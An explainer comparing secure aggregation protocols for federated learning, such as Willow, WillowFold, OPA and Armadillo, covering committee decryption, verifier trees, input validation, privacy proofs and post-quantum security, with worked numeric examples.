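Nobody holds the committee's whole private key. Member j draws a private share skⱼ and publishes pkⱼ = −u·skⱼ + eⱼ, where u is a public random polynomial and eⱼ is a small error. The committee's public key, pk, is the sum of these public shares. To encrypt a masking key k, a client draws a small random v and two small errors, and computes

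c₀ = pk·v + e₀ + Δk and c₁ = u·v + e₁.

Each member receives c₁ and returns c₁·skⱼ plus noise. When the server adds all the answers to c₀, the large terms cancel and leave Δk plus an error that rounding removes.

For example, let the modulus be 1000, u = 7 and Δ = 100, and let two members hold the private shares 3 and 5. With errors of 1 and −1, their public shares are 980 and 964, which add up to 944. A client that encrypts the number 4 with v = 2 and errors of 1 gets c₀ = 289 and c₁ = 15. The members calculate 15 × 3 = 45 and 15 × 5 = 75, add noise, and return 51 and 66. The server computes 289 + 51 + 66 = 406, which rounds to 400 and decodes to 4. Without the noise, the server could divide each answer by 15 and learn the private shares. In Willow's experiments, this noise is about 50 bits long.

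Decryption takes two rounds. In the first, each member encrypts its answer under a fresh key, sends it, and splits the key into shares for the other members. In the second, the members release the shares needed to decrypt the answers. If they sent their answers unencrypted, a colluding member could wait for the others' answers and work out the result before deciding whether to stop the run. Members also hold shares of one another's private keys, so they can replace a member that drops out.

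### How many committee members may collude?

The server tells the committee which of its members have failed to answer, so the committee also relies on the server to report who is participating. A malicious server could give members different reports to try to collect enough shares to rebuild every honest member's private key, which would let it decrypt whatever it chose.

Willow prevents this with the counting rule that the 2017 protocol and OPA use. Suppose that the committee has 100 members, that 30 collude with the server, and that rebuilding a private key takes 66 shares. An honest member continues only if the server lists at least 66 members as present, so each honest member releases key shares for at most 34 absent members. Honest members therefore release, on average, at most 34 shares of each honest member's key. For at least one of these keys, the server gets no more than 34 shares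 from them, and the colluders' 30 shares bring the total to at most 64, which is too few to rebuild the key. Decryption needs every private key, so one missing key protects the ciphertexts.

Bell-Clark and colleagues say their protocol tolerates a corrupt minority of the committee. Their detailed theorem requires 2t > m + c, where m is the number of members, c is the number that collude and t is the threshold. To withstand 49 colluders out of 100, t must be at least 75, so the run stops if 26 members stay silent. The proof also assumes that at least t members are honest. Together, these conditions allow at most 33 colluders out of 100, which is close to the one-third limit in Flamingo and OPA.

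Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou object that Willow's committee has to keep private keys and communicate in two rounds of setup and two of decryption, while OPA's members communicate once and keep nothing. The one advantage they concede is that a Willow client encrypts its masking key once, whatever the size of the committee, whereas an OPA client has to encrypt a share for each member.

They also doubt that one setup can serve several sums. Against a malicious server, a Willow client adds a second mask much like OPA's and encrypts its seed under a second committee key. The committee later gives the server the private half of that key, so the next sum needs a new one. Bell-Clark and colleagues say that a committee can generate the main key once and use it for several sums, but each sum would still need a new second key.

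The second mask is there for the privacy proof, and Bell-Clark and colleagues show that the proof needs something like it. They consider a colluding client that waits until all the honest clients have reported, then submits as its input a hash of everything the server has received. The simulator must commit to its fake record of those messages before it learns the honest clients' sum. Afterwards, it can change the result only through the committee's messages. If these are much shorter than the vectors, there are too few possible messages to make the record decode to every possible sum. The second mask avoids this problem, as it does in OPA, because once the simulator learns the sum, it can still set a hash output that has the same length as the vector.

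### Correlated ciphertexts

The property that lets the server add encrypted keys also lets a dishonest client combine them. A client that can see what others have sent, perhaps because it colludes with the server, could build its "encrypted key" from theirs instead of choosing its own key. It would not know what its ciphertext contained, but it could make most of the other clients' keys cancel out of the total. The committee would then decrypt what looked like an ordinary sum and expose one client's key, even if the server followed the protocol.

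Willow therefore requires each client to attach a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the key inside its ciphertext. A client that assembled its ciphertext from other clients' ciphertexts would not know this key. Committee members must likewise prove that they know their private shares. Otherwise, the last member to publish could choose a public share that cancelled the others and so control the joint key.

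Bell-Clark and colleagues use Bulletproofs, a proof system based on elliptic curves. The proof concerns only the random masking key, so a phone can prepare it before having any data to report.

### A tree of commitments

Proofs of knowledge stop clients from copying one another, but a malicious server could still add one client's contribution several times or ask the committee to decrypt one client's key. To prevent this, Willow introduces verifiers, who check the server's addition and sign the ciphertext that the committee may decrypt.

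The server first makes a commitment to each encrypted key. A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Willow's commitments are additive, which means anyone can combine commitments to two values into a commitment to their sum. The server places these commitments at the leaves of a binary tree, sorted by client number, along with the clients' proofs. Each node above the leaves combines the commitments in the two nodes below it, so the root is a commitment to the sum of all the encrypted keys.

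Suppose, for simplicity, that four clients' encrypted keys are the numbers 310, 75, 520 and 66. The middle nodes are commitments to 385 and 586, and the root is a commitment to 971. The verifier checks that

- every client's proof is valid,
- the commitments add up to a commitment to the ciphertext that the server wants decrypted, and
- no client number appears twice.

If the server asks for 520 alone, its request does not match the root. If it counts client 3 twice to reach 1491, the tree must contain two leaves with the number 3. The server cannot relabel one of them as client 5, because each client ties its proof to its own number.

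An honest verifier signs only one ciphertext per aggregation, and the committee decrypts only ciphertexts that the verifiers have signed. The server therefore cannot obtain two overlapping key sums and subtract one from the other. The verifier can also see how many clients the tree contains and could reject a tree with too few, although Willow's ideal functionality sets no minimum.

The tree contains no ciphertexts, because a verifier can check each proof against the commitment alone. The tree takes less than 1.5 kilobytes per client and contains nothing private, so the server can publish it for anyone to inspect. A client could check whether the server had left out its leaf, though it would still need a receipt to show that its message had arrived.

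The verifiers never examine the masked vectors. Privacy does not require them to, because the key sum unmasks only a total over the clients in the tree. But the server alone computes the final result and can announce a false one. To address this weakness, *SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit one-shot protocols for tampering with the result, and *FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a one-shot protocol with a verifiable result.

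### Full checks and random checks

Verifiers need no secrets, so a second company, a group of clients or the decryption committee itself could do the checking. This assumes that fewer than half of the verifiers collude with the server. If the same parties decrypt and verify, Bell-Clark and colleagues require the corrupt fractions for the two roles to add up to less than half.

In the stricter version, a public source of randomness assigns verifiers to small groups, and each group checks one section of the tree. Each group is still large enough that it almost certainly has enough honest members to block a false signature. The committee decrypts only if enough members of every group have signed.

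The cheaper version relies on spot checks. If honest verifiers check s random stretches of w leaves each in a tree with n leaves, a server that cheats at one leaf escapes with probability

(1 − w/n)^s ≤ e^(−ws/n).

The honest verifiers must together make about 2.3n leaf checks to catch a cheating server 90% of the time, the example Bell-Clark and colleagues give. Their experiments use a 70% chance of detection, which takes about 1.2n checks. They recommend spot checks where the server's operator has a reputation to lose, since even at the 90% setting a server that cheats once has a 10% chance of going undetected.

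Even spot checks are a lot of work for phones. With a million clients and 100 verifiers, 50 of them honest, each verifier has to check about 46,000 leaves for a 90% chance of detection. At the measured 407 milliseconds per proof, that takes about five hours of computing. With 1,000 verifiers, each needs about half an hour.

### What Willow costs

Bell-Clark and colleagues measured the following costs per client.

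| Vector length | Client upload | Client encryption | Server addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53 KB | 2.7 ms | 0.016 ms |
| 100,000 | 494 KB | 8.5 ms | 0.044 ms |
| 10 million | 38 MB | 260 ms | 3.3 ms |

The proofs take far longer than the encryption. A client needs up to 1.8 seconds to make one, and the server needs up to 407 milliseconds to check it. Flamingo's server spends about 2.5 milliseconds on each client, and LERNA's spends about 0.25. Bell-Clark and colleagues argue that the difference matters less than it seems, because the server can check proofs in parallel as clients arrive. They estimate that the server's computation for a million clients would cost less than 50 cents at June 2024 cloud prices. Batch checking, which they had not yet implemented, should lower that cost.

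The committee's communication and computation do not depend on the length of the vectors. Each decryptor exchanges about 124 kilobytes. It needs up to 1.7 seconds during setup to prove that it knows its private share, and less than 120 milliseconds for decryption. The total work of verification, however, grows in proportion to the number of clients. If the number of verifiers grows with the square root of the number of clients, committee members communicate less than those in Flamingo once there are more than 100,000 clients, even with full checks.

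### WillowFold

*WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the committee's workload so that it grows only logarithmically with the number of clients. Three of the paper's six authors also worked on Willow. The protocol uses proof-carrying data, a technique for long computations in which each intermediate result comes with a proof that all the steps leading to it were correct. The server can extend the proof as contributions arrive, and the committee checks only the final proof.

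With 8 million clients, this proof is smaller than 60 kilobytes and takes less than a second to check. At 1.5 kilobytes per client, Willow's tree would take up about 12 gigabytes. WillowFold's server also needs to store only a 4-byte number for each client, or 32 megabytes in total, instead of the full contributions to the tree.

Hafezi and colleagues also found a gap in Willow's security proof. Willow requires proofs of knowledge, but they showed that ruling out correlated ciphertexts takes a stronger property, simulation extractability.

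The difference arises because a simulator does not know the honest clients' secrets, so it may have to show the adversary fake proofs that look valid. An ordinary proof of knowledge guarantees that whoever produces a valid proof knows the secret, but this guarantee need not hold for someone who has seen fake proofs and might be able to adapt them. It does hold with a simulation-extractable system. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou use the same notion in TAPAS. WillowFold closes the gap with a proof system that Hafezi and colleagues show is simulation-extractable.

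### Clients that do not exist

A tree with a million leaves does not show that a million people took part, because Willow has no PKI for ordinary clients. A malicious server can still group one real client with invented ones, whose proofs are valid, and work out the real client's vector from the total. Bell-Clark and colleagues say that no protocol can prevent this attack if nobody can verify the clients' identities.

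This is the main disagreement with OPA's designers, who want every client to sign its messages. Signatures help only if the server cannot register keys for fake phones, so someone else has to control the registry. Bell-Clark and colleagues consider a PKI for all clients unrealistic for a service that any phone may join at any time.

Willow suggests differential privacy as a mitigation. Its guarantee for one person does not depend on the other entries, so it still holds if the server made them all up. But the noise must come from parties the server does not control. In a scheme like FLDP, which divides the noise among the clients, a real client among 999 invented ones would be protected by only a thousandth of the intended noise variance.

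Bell-Clark and colleagues therefore propose that a group with an honest majority, such as the decryptors or verifiers, should submit the noise. Its members would send noise vectors the way clients send inputs, and the verifiers would check that the server had included them. With 100 members, of whom 49 may be corrupt and add no noise, each would need to add 1/51 of the required variance. If all 100 were honest, the total noise would have nearly twice the required variance.

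The tree matters here too, because if the server could count a real client ten times, that client's contribution would be ten times as large against the same noise. But the mitigation removes one of Willow's main advantages, because committee members would have to send vectors as long as the clients' own. With 10 million entries, that could mean about 38 megabytes each. Differential privacy also makes the sum less accurate. Bell-Clark and colleagues present it as a possible extension, and their security theorem does not cover it.

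### Several servers in place of one

Willow can also run with a second server that acts as both decryptor and verifier. This server handles only encrypted keys and the tree, so its work does not depend on the length of the vectors. This setup needs no committee elections and only a trivial PKI, but privacy then depends entirely on the two servers not colluding.

*Mario*, by Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu, divides the server's role more evenly among n servers. The servers jointly generate a Ring-LWE public key, and each client encrypts its whole update under that key. A leading server adds the ciphertexts, and at least t servers must cooperate to decrypt the sum. Before decrypting, the servers check that the ciphertext is the sum of the clients' messages, because a malicious leader could otherwise submit one client's ciphertext instead.

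Raising t, the number of servers needed to decrypt, improves privacy but makes decryption easier to block. With five servers and t = 5, four corrupt servers cannot read an honest client's update, but any one server can stop decryption. With t = 3, the protocol can finish without two of the servers, but three corrupt ones could decrypt everything. Nguyen and colleagues promise a correct result as long as fewer than half the servers are malicious. This is stronger robustness than the single-server protocols offer, since it covers corrupt servers as well as corrupt clients.

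Nguyen and colleagues note that Willow can be extended to several servers but covers only the case of one malicious aggregating server. They also argue that servers that share the model can detect if one of them sends clients an altered version. However, Mario needs several operators with substantial hardware. Its servers' communication grows with the product of the number of servers, the number of clients and the length of the model, whereas Willow's committee never handles the long vectors.

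Conflicting messages remain a problem when the server's role is divided among several servers. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the servers share a broadcast channel that lets everyone confirm they received the same message. They suggest using a trusted auditor, a consensus protocol or a blockchain for this. They also require at least two honest clients. In their tests, their protocol, Mario, ran 3.4 times as fast as Elsa, an earlier two-server protocol.

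Aggregation by several servers is already in production. Divvi Up's *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* describes a service built on the Distributed Aggregation Protocol, which the Internet Engineering Task Force is standardising. The servers compute sums and histograms together, and no single server sees an individual contribution.

### Is Willow in use?

Google has announced a system that closely resembles Willow, though it has not said that it uses Willow. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), by two of Willow's authors, describes a lattice-based protocol in which each phone sends one message and the server can add both the ciphertexts and the keys. Small committees of phones help the server decrypt the total, to which the system adds noise for differential privacy. The paper's acknowledgements include Willow's other three authors.

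The first named user is SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect people from unwanted content. It checks content on the phone, so its developers cannot see how often its classifiers are right. Gascón and Raykova wrote in May 2026 that SafetyCore will use the new system to measure this. They did not name Willow or give a committee size, a privacy budget or the number of phones.

Google also runs the aggregation inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running, so outsiders can check that the program matches the published code. Gascón and Raykova explain that researchers regularly find ways to extract data from such hardware, and that encryption protects individual contributions if this happens.

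Their post does not mention separate verifiers. The attested hardware may be the verifier, since Bell-Clark and colleagues had listed it as one option. If so, breaking the hardware would not by itself reveal the phones' data, but it could remove the check on which sum the server asks the committee to decrypt.

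## Why is privacy against a malicious server hard to prove together with input checks?

Willow's verifiers check that the server has added up the clients' encrypted keys correctly, but nobody checks what the clients put in their vectors. One client that submits enormous numbers can ruin the total, and its mask hides this. Input validation requires each client to prove that its hidden vector is within bounds. But the usual privacy proof against a malicious server requires changing part of a client's mask later, which is impossible once the client has committed to the mask.

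### Bounding a vector that nobody can see

RoFL (Lycklama and colleagues, 2023), ACORN and Armadillo all bound two norms of a client's vector. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, and the L₂ norm is the vector's length, or the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In Armadillo's experiments, Ma and colleagues allow entries between −6 and 6 and a length of at most 512. A vector of 16,384 entries that all equal 6 would meet the L∞ bound but exceed the L₂ bound, because its length is 768.

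A client can prove such a bound using the fact that every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares. To prove that an entry x lies between −6 and 6, the client finds four whole numbers whose squares add up to 36 − x². If x is 5, the squares must add up to 11, which is 9 + 1 + 1 + 0. If x is 7, they would have to add up to −13, which is impossible. The client commits to x and the four numbers and proves in zero knowledge that x² and the four squares add up to 36. Since the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, a cheating client could look for huge numbers whose squares wrap around to 36, so the client also proves that the committed numbers are too small to wrap around. Armadillo uses a more efficient variant with three squares for single entries.

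Ma and colleagues cite experiments in the RoFL paper in which these two bounds stopped many severe attacks on the trained model. They also cite subtler attacks that stay within such bounds and still do damage.

### What the simulator needs to know too early

A malicious server can drop clients after seeing their masked vectors, so the simulator has to send fake vectors before it knows which sum they must decode to. If the server is only honest-but-curious, Bell-Clark and colleagues explain, the proof can treat the set of dropouts as given in advance, so the simulator can first ask the ideal party for the right sum and then construct fake vectors that decode to it.

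Against a malicious server, the hashed second mask in OPA and Willow lets the simulator match the correct sum after it has already sent its messages. Suppose that three honest clients hold 4, 7 and 2, that arithmetic is modulo 100, and that the LWE masks have already been removed. The simulator doesn't have the inputs, so it sends the random numbers 35, 80 and 21. The server drops the third client, and the ideal party returns 11, the sum for the other two. The server will now receive the seeds of clients 1 and 2, hash them and subtract the results from 35 + 80 = 115, so the simulator sets the first seed's hash to 60 and the second's to 44. The server calculates 115 − 104 = 11, as it would have in a real run. If the server had kept all three clients, the simulator would have chosen hashes that add up to 23, which gives the total of 13.

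Cryptographers call this programming the random oracle. Nobody can choose the outputs of a real hash function, so this kind of proof applies to an idealised version of the protocol, though cryptographers widely accept it as evidence. Ma and colleagues list Flamingo, Willow, OPA and the 2020 protocol of Bell and colleagues among those whose privacy proofs use the technique.

### Willow's impossibility theorem

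For protocols like Willow, some such device is unavoidable. Bell-Clark and colleagues prove that no protocol can meet their natural goal, the ideal functionality described earlier, under these conditions:

- the proof is in the standard model, which has no idealised hash function;
- clients contribute asynchronously, so a colluding client can wait until all the others have reported;
- everything the parties send after the clients' contributions grows more slowly than the length of the vectors.

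The theorem holds even for an honest-but-curious server that colludes with one malicious client, the one described earlier that submits a hash of everything the server has received. The hash fixes the simulator's fake record in advance, so only the later messages can affect which sum the record decodes to. If a sum takes 160 million bits to write down and the later messages total 10 million bits, for example, the record can decode to at most 2^10,000,000 of the 2^160,000,000 possible sums. The simulator fails because the chance that the correct sum is among them is negligible.

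A designer can avoid this difficulty by dropping any one of the conditions. Programming a random oracle drops the first, and allowing longer late messages would drop the third. Ma and colleagues mention that clients could secret-share their entire vectors with the committee, but they consider the extra communication undesirable.

Bell-Clark and colleagues also offer a weaker goal, which a protocol can meet in the standard model. Their relaxed ideal party first gives the adversary an encryption of the honest clients' sum. The adversary then chooses the colluders' inputs and decides whether to abort, and receives the key only after that. Colluders can make their inputs depend on the ciphertext, but they cannot decrypt it until those choices are fixed. Willow's variant for an honest-but-curious server meets this weaker goal, while its malicious-server variant meets the natural goal with a programmed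 random oracle.

### A committed mask cannot change

Armadillo (Ma et al., released November 2025, revised 2026) argues that programming conflicts with input validation. If a client hides its vector x with the hashed mask, it has to link x to the masked message to prove that the x inside is small. The client therefore commits to the hash output and proves that it computed this output correctly.

In the example with 4, 7 and 2, the simulator would have to attach a commitment to client 2's fake vector before it could determine the required hash output. Suppose it committed to 10. When the server drops client 3, the simulator needs 44, but it has already committed to 10. The proof fails because commitments are designed to prevent this substitution.

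Ma and colleagues make one exception, for commitments that the simulator can reopen to a different value. Armadillo uses Pedersen commitments. To commit to a number v, a client picks a random r and publishes gᵛhʳ, where g and h are public elements of a group. Anyone who knows the number t with h = gᵗ can reopen the commitment to a different value. For example, in a group of order 11 with t = 3, committing to 4 with r = 2 gives g¹⁰, and so does committing to 7 with r = 1. No real party should know t, but a simulator that chooses g and h could.

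The exception thus covers a standard tool, so the obstacle looks less final than Ma and colleagues suggest by calling it an "impossibility". But a designer using a reopenable commitment would still have to extend the argument to the whole protocol, including the proofs attached to each commitment.

Ma and colleagues' result rules out one way of proving aggregation protocols secure against a malicious server. It gives no attack, and they state that it does not rule out protocols with this security. Programming a random oracle is also not always a problem. Armadillo's own privacy proof does so to fake the clients' zero-knowledge proofs, and this causes no conflict because no client has to prove that it computed those hash outputs correctly.

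### The claims of RoFL and ACORN

RoFL adds proofs of bounded inputs to the 2017 protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues. Like RoFL, the ACORN-detect version of ACORN stops the run if it finds a cheating client, while the ACORN-robust version removes that client and continues. According to Ma and colleagues, RoFL and ACORN-detect both claim privacy against a malicious server, but neither paper gives a formal proof that covers the input checks. They add that the usual simulation fails unless the commitments can be reopened. Bell and colleagues did prove security for ACORN's Ring-LWE aggregation, so the dispute over their work is about combining the aggregation with input checks.

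ACORN-detect illustrates the conflict. Each client commits to its vector and to its total mask, then proves that the vector is within bounds and that its message is the sum of the two. Later, the server reconstructs the sum of the masks and checks it against the commitments. A simulator that adjusted a mask after the server chose its dropouts would fail this check.

Ma and colleagues also found a practical flaw in ACORN-detect. A client can send its masked vector and commitments, then lose its connection before sending what the server needs to check the mask. The server has already included that client in the sum, so the check fails and the run stops, even though everyone was honest. Their fix moves the check into a separate round and counts only clients that complete it, bringing the total to seven rounds.

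Bell and colleagues claim privacy for ACORN-robust only against an honest-but-curious server. When the server identifies a cheating client, it recovers all that client's masks to remove its contribution. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious server could accuse an honest client and read its vector. Ma and colleagues suggest that the server could be required to attach proof of the misbehaviour, which would add communication.

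### Do OPA and Willow support both?

In the abstract of OPA, Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou claim both malicious security with abort and input validation. They also list input validation among OPA's advantages over Willow, but elsewhere in the paper they leave support for it to future research. These statements may come from different drafts, but they make it unclear how far the protocol supports input validation.

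Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's OPA uses the threshold rule and the hashed second mask against a malicious server, and lattice-based zero-knowledge proofs against malicious clients. The server checks most of these proofs, while each committee member checks only that its share matches a commitment. If a client has to prove a bound on a vector that also carries the hashed mask, Armadillo's argument applies to OPA. Armadillo, which Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou wrote with two co-authors, names OPA as a protocol whose proof programs a random oracle. Separate evidence for each guarantee is not enough to establish both together. That would take a theorem about one protocol that has both the hashed masks and the client proofs.

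The same question arises in a milder form for Willow, which leaves out input validation. Bell-Clark and colleagues believe that ACORN's techniques are compatible with Willow because both protocols encrypt vectors in the same way. This is plausible for the variant with an honest-but-curious server, where the ciphertext contains the vector itself. In the malicious-server variant, the ciphertext contains the vector plus a hashed mask, so a proof about the vector would also have to account for the mask.

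### How Armadillo removes cheating clients

In Armadillo, Ma and colleagues gave up privacy against a malicious server and concentrated on malicious clients. The protocol takes three rounds and uses a single LWE mask per client and a committee of 512 clients called decryptors.

1. Each client encrypts its vector as y = As + e + Δx and splits its key s into packed Shamir shares, one for each decryptor. It sends the server the ciphertext, the encrypted shares, commitments to its secret values, and proofs that it did all this correctly.
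2. The server discards clients whose proofs fail and forwards the encrypted shares with their commitments. Each decryptor checks its shares and complains about any that do not match.
3. The server checks the complaints and tells the decryptors which clients to remove. They add up their shares of the remaining keys and return the totals, from which the server reconstructs the key sum.

A ciphertext with 16,000 entries involves 16,000 equations, which the client combines into one before proving it. The server supplies a random number r, in practice through a hash, and the client multiplies the equations by 1, r, r² and so on, then adds them up. In the earlier LWE example, client 1 had the key 12, the errors (1, −1), the input (1, 2) and the ciphertext (185, 355). With r = 3, the left side of the combined equation is 185 + 3 × 355 = 1250, and the right side is (7 + 39) × 12 + (1 − 3) + 100 ×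 (1 + 6) = 1250. With Armadillo's modulus, a 253-bit prime, an incorrect ciphertext would almost never pass this test.

The client must also prove that its errors are small. With Δ = 100, an "error" of 300 would add 3 to the decoded total and bypass the limit on the input.

A similar test covers the shares. In the earlier example, the secret 5 lay on the line 5 + 3x, and the first two shares were 8 and 11. For any straight line, the secret minus twice the first share plus the second share is zero, and here 5 − 2 × 8 + 11 = 0. If the client had changed the second share to 12, the result would have been 1. Armadillo's clients prove a randomised version of this equation for polynomials of degree 331 to show that the committed shares are shares of the committed key.

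A client can still commit to the right share and send a decryptor a different one. If it sends a good share to one decryptor and a bad one to another, the first includes the client in its total and the second leaves it out. The totals then cover different sets of clients and can't be combined. This is the problem of conflicting participant lists again, but caused by a client instead of the server.

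A decryptor that complains reveals the bad share and proves that it decrypted the client's message correctly. The server can then verify that the share does not match the commitment, so a malicious decryptor cannot frame an honest client.

The server can also tolerate some wrong totals from the committee, because it uses error correction. Any 332 correct totals determine the polynomial, and decoding works as long as twice the number of wrong totals plus the number of missing ones is at most 180. If 26 decryptors send wrong totals and another 26 send nothing, about 5% each, that sum is 78. But packing 256 key numbers into each polynomial weakens the protection against collusion. The shares hide a key from any 76 decryptors, about 15% of the committee, whereas Flamingo and OPA can tolerate close to a third if few members drop out.

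### Why complaints need an honest server

A complaint opens an encrypted share, so an attacker might provoke a complaint to learn an honest client's key. For example, a client colluding with the server could copy an honest client's encrypted shares and submit them as its own. Armadillo prevents this by binding each ciphertext to a label that identifies the aggregation, the client and the decryptor. A copy submitted under another client's name is invalid, and a complaint about an invalid ciphertext reveals nothing.

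Labels do not help if the server is malicious. Ma and colleagues explain that such a server could forward an honest client's ciphertext with the wrong commitment. The honest decryptor would notice the mismatch and file a complaint, which would open the ciphertext. Their privacy proof therefore assumes that the server forwards every commitment correctly. Reopenable commitments would not remove this weakness, because it is in the protocol, not the simulation.

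Armadillo also avoids Willow's impossibility theorem by defining privacy differently. In its definition, the ideal party gives the adversary the honest clients' sum without first requiring the colluders' inputs, so a colluder's hash cannot make the simulator fail.

### Rounds, time and bandwidth

Ma and colleagues measured these costs on an Apple M4 processor, with one thread for the client and eight for the server.

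| | About 1,000 entries | About 16,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Client computation | 1.1 s | 15 s |
| Client upload | 166 KB | 660 KB |
| Server time per additional client | 3 ms | 15 ms |

At the longer length, proving that the client's input is within bounds takes about 8 of the 15 seconds, and proving that the LWE errors are small takes most of the rest. A decryptor takes 0.08 seconds to decrypt and check the shares of 1,000 clients.

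Armadillo's main advantage over ACORN-robust is that it needs fewer rounds. With 1,000 clients, ACORN-robust needs 9 rounds to have at least a 90% chance of finishing if 1% of clients are corrupt, and 13 if 10% are. Its server also has to wait longer for slow clients in each round, because a protocol that tolerates 10% dropouts in total can lose about 3.3% of clients per round over 3 rounds, but only 1.1% over 9. In the simulations, Armadillo's server waited 12 seconds per round, while ACORN-robust's waited 22.5 to 25.5 seconds. Complete runs took 37 to 55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust.

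Bell and colleagues had not implemented ACORN-robust, so Ma and colleagues estimated its client costs by counting operations. They left out its server's computation, which favors ACORN-robust in the comparison. The large gap comes mostly from waiting, so its accuracy depends on how well the simulated delays match those of real phones.

The proofs also make the ciphertexts large. Armadillo uses one 253-bit modulus for both LWE and the proof system, so each entry takes 32 bytes, compared with less than 4 bytes in Willow's setting with 1,000 clients and 100,000 entries. A smaller modulus is possible but would require further proofs. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models on phones and similar devices, and place large language models out of scope.

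To speed up decoding, they use a sparse matrix A with only 32 nonzero numbers among the 256 in each row. They estimate that this makes the LWE problem as hard as one with a key of 216 numbers and an ordinary matrix. Against known attacks on ordinary computers, the estimate is 131 bits of security if the server learns nothing about the keys and errors, and 121 bits once it learns their sums, slightly below the usual target of 128.

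## Does resting on Learning with Errors make the whole protocol post-quantum?

As far as anyone knows, Armadillo's LWE masks would resist a large quantum computer, but the encryption that protects the shares of its masking keys would not, because it relies on a Diffie–Hellman assumption. An attacker who decrypted enough shares could rebuild a client's key and subtract the mask without solving any LWE problem, so each part of a protocol needs to be checked separately.

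### Five protocols, part by part

An LWE mask protects a vector only while the masking key stays secret, so every protocol needs a way to send key material confidentially to the parties that help unmask the sum. Most also need signatures or trusted public keys to verify who sent a message, and several need zero-knowledge proofs. Some privacy proofs treat a hash function as a random oracle. Italics in the table mark inferences from how a protocol works.

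| Protocol | Masks | Key material | Zero-knowledge proofs | Signatures and trusted keys | Random oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLDP | Plain LWE | Shamir shares between clients; *as safe as their channels* | None | No signatures on the participant list | *Not needed for the masks* |
| OPA | LWR or plain LWE | Encrypted Shamir shares; *as safe as that encryption* | Lattice-based | Client signatures; *as safe as the chosen scheme* | For the second mask |
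| Willow | Ring-LWE | Ring-LWE encryption to the committee; *members' own key shares are as safe as their channels* | Bulletproofs on an elliptic curve | Only for committee members and verifiers | For the second mask and the proofs |
| WillowFold | *Ring-LWE, as in Willow* | *As in Willow* | Proof-carrying data; *depends on the proof system* | *As in Willow* | *As in Willow* |
| Armadillo | Plain LWE with a sparse matrix | Shamir shares under Diffie–Hellman encryption | Built on Pedersen commitments | *Trusted keys for the decryptors* | For the proofs |

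Willow mixes the two kinds of cryptography most visibly. Both of its encryption layers use Ring-LWE, with polynomials of 1,024 to 16,384 coefficients for the vectors and 4,096 for the keys. Its proofs use the elliptic curve curve25519, on which Shor's algorithm would compute discrete logarithms. Bell-Clark and colleagues chose Bulletproofs because they are short and a server can check many at once, but they say other proof systems would also work. Designers can build proof-carrying data from elliptic curves, hash functions or lattices, so the technique alone does not determine whether WillowFold is post-quantum.

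No quantum computer threatens Shamir sharing itself, but the shares have to travel, and in most of these systems they travel through the server.

### Traffic recorded now and decrypted later

An attacker can store encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a large quantum computer exists. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning with Lattice-Based Hybrid Encryption for Quantum-Resilient Medical AI* (Lansiaux, 2026) points out that medical data must stay confidential for a patient's lifetime, but a scan encrypted with RSA-2048 today may become readable within 15 to 20 years.

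In secure aggregation, the server is the party best placed to record traffic. A post-quantum connection between each phone and the server would protect against eavesdroppers on the network, but not against the server or anyone who later obtained its logs. The conclusions below about the five protocols are inferences from their designs.

An attacker who can break the Diffie–Hellman encryption could read Armadillo's recorded traffic. The server stores each client's masked vector along with 512 encrypted shares of that client's key. After decrypting any 332 of those shares, the attacker could recover the key and use it to unmask the vector.

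FLDP and OPA leave more of the choice of encryption to whoever deploys them. If clients encrypt their shares with a post-quantum scheme, the recorded traffic should stay unreadable. If they use ordinary elliptic-curve encryption, both protocols fail in the same way as Armadillo. OPA's second mask would not help, because clients also send its seed to the committee in shares.

A Willow client encrypts both its vector and its masking key under Ring-LWE, so its message looks safe on its own. But the committee members also send one another shares of their private keys over secure channels, and Bell-Clark and colleagues let the server relay these messages. If the channels use classical key exchange, a later attacker with a quantum computer could read the shares, rebuild the committee's private key and decrypt every masking key sent under it. The two-server version avoids this because its single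 second server doesn't need to split its key into shares.

Old zero-knowledge proofs are much less of a problem. In the earlier Pedersen example, which used a group of order 11, the commitment g¹⁰ opened to 4 with r = 2 and to 7 with r = 1. It also opens to each of the other nine values with a suitable r, so even someone who can compute every discrete logarithm in the group cannot tell which value the client committed to. Recorded signatures are harmless because they are not used to hide anything.

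### Forgery by an attacker who already has a quantum computer

Pedersen commitments fail in a different way if the attacker has the quantum computer during the run. Shor's algorithm would find the secret number t that links g and h, and the attacker could then open a commitment to any value it chose and produce valid-looking proofs of false statements.

This would undermine Willow's privacy (again by inference). A colluding client could forge a proof for an "encrypted key" built from other clients' ciphertexts, or the server could reopen a commitment to match a ciphertext other than the checked sum. Either way, the committee could decrypt one client's key even though Ring-LWE remained unbroken. Forging the proof requires only a colluding client, so this attack affects even the variant for an honest-but-curious server.

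Armadillo's proofs mainly protect the sum. A client that could forge them could submit an enormous vector or inconsistent shares, and the protocol would no longer be robust. A quantum attacker could also read the shares during the run, so privacy would fail.

OPA's lattice-based proofs should resist a quantum attacker, but its signatures are vulnerable. An attacker who can forge client signatures can impersonate all clients but one and so isolate that client's vector. Forged certificates would be worse, because in any of the committee protocols they would let the server replace the members' public keys with its own and decrypt the key material directly.

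The two threats have different deadlines. Forging a signature on a participant list fifteen years after the run achieves nothing, because the committee has already answered. Encryption has to be post-quantum before the first sensitive message is sent. Ryan (2026) gives the same reason for the internet's faster adoption of post-quantum key exchange than post-quantum signatures in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

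### Proofs that assume an ordinary attacker

The privacy proofs for OPA and for Willow's malicious-server variant let the simulator choose a hash output as long as nobody has requested it yet. A classical attacker computes one hash at a time, so it is clear which outputs have been requested. A quantum attacker can evaluate the hash function on a superposition of all possible inputs, which makes it much less clear what it means for an output to have been requested.

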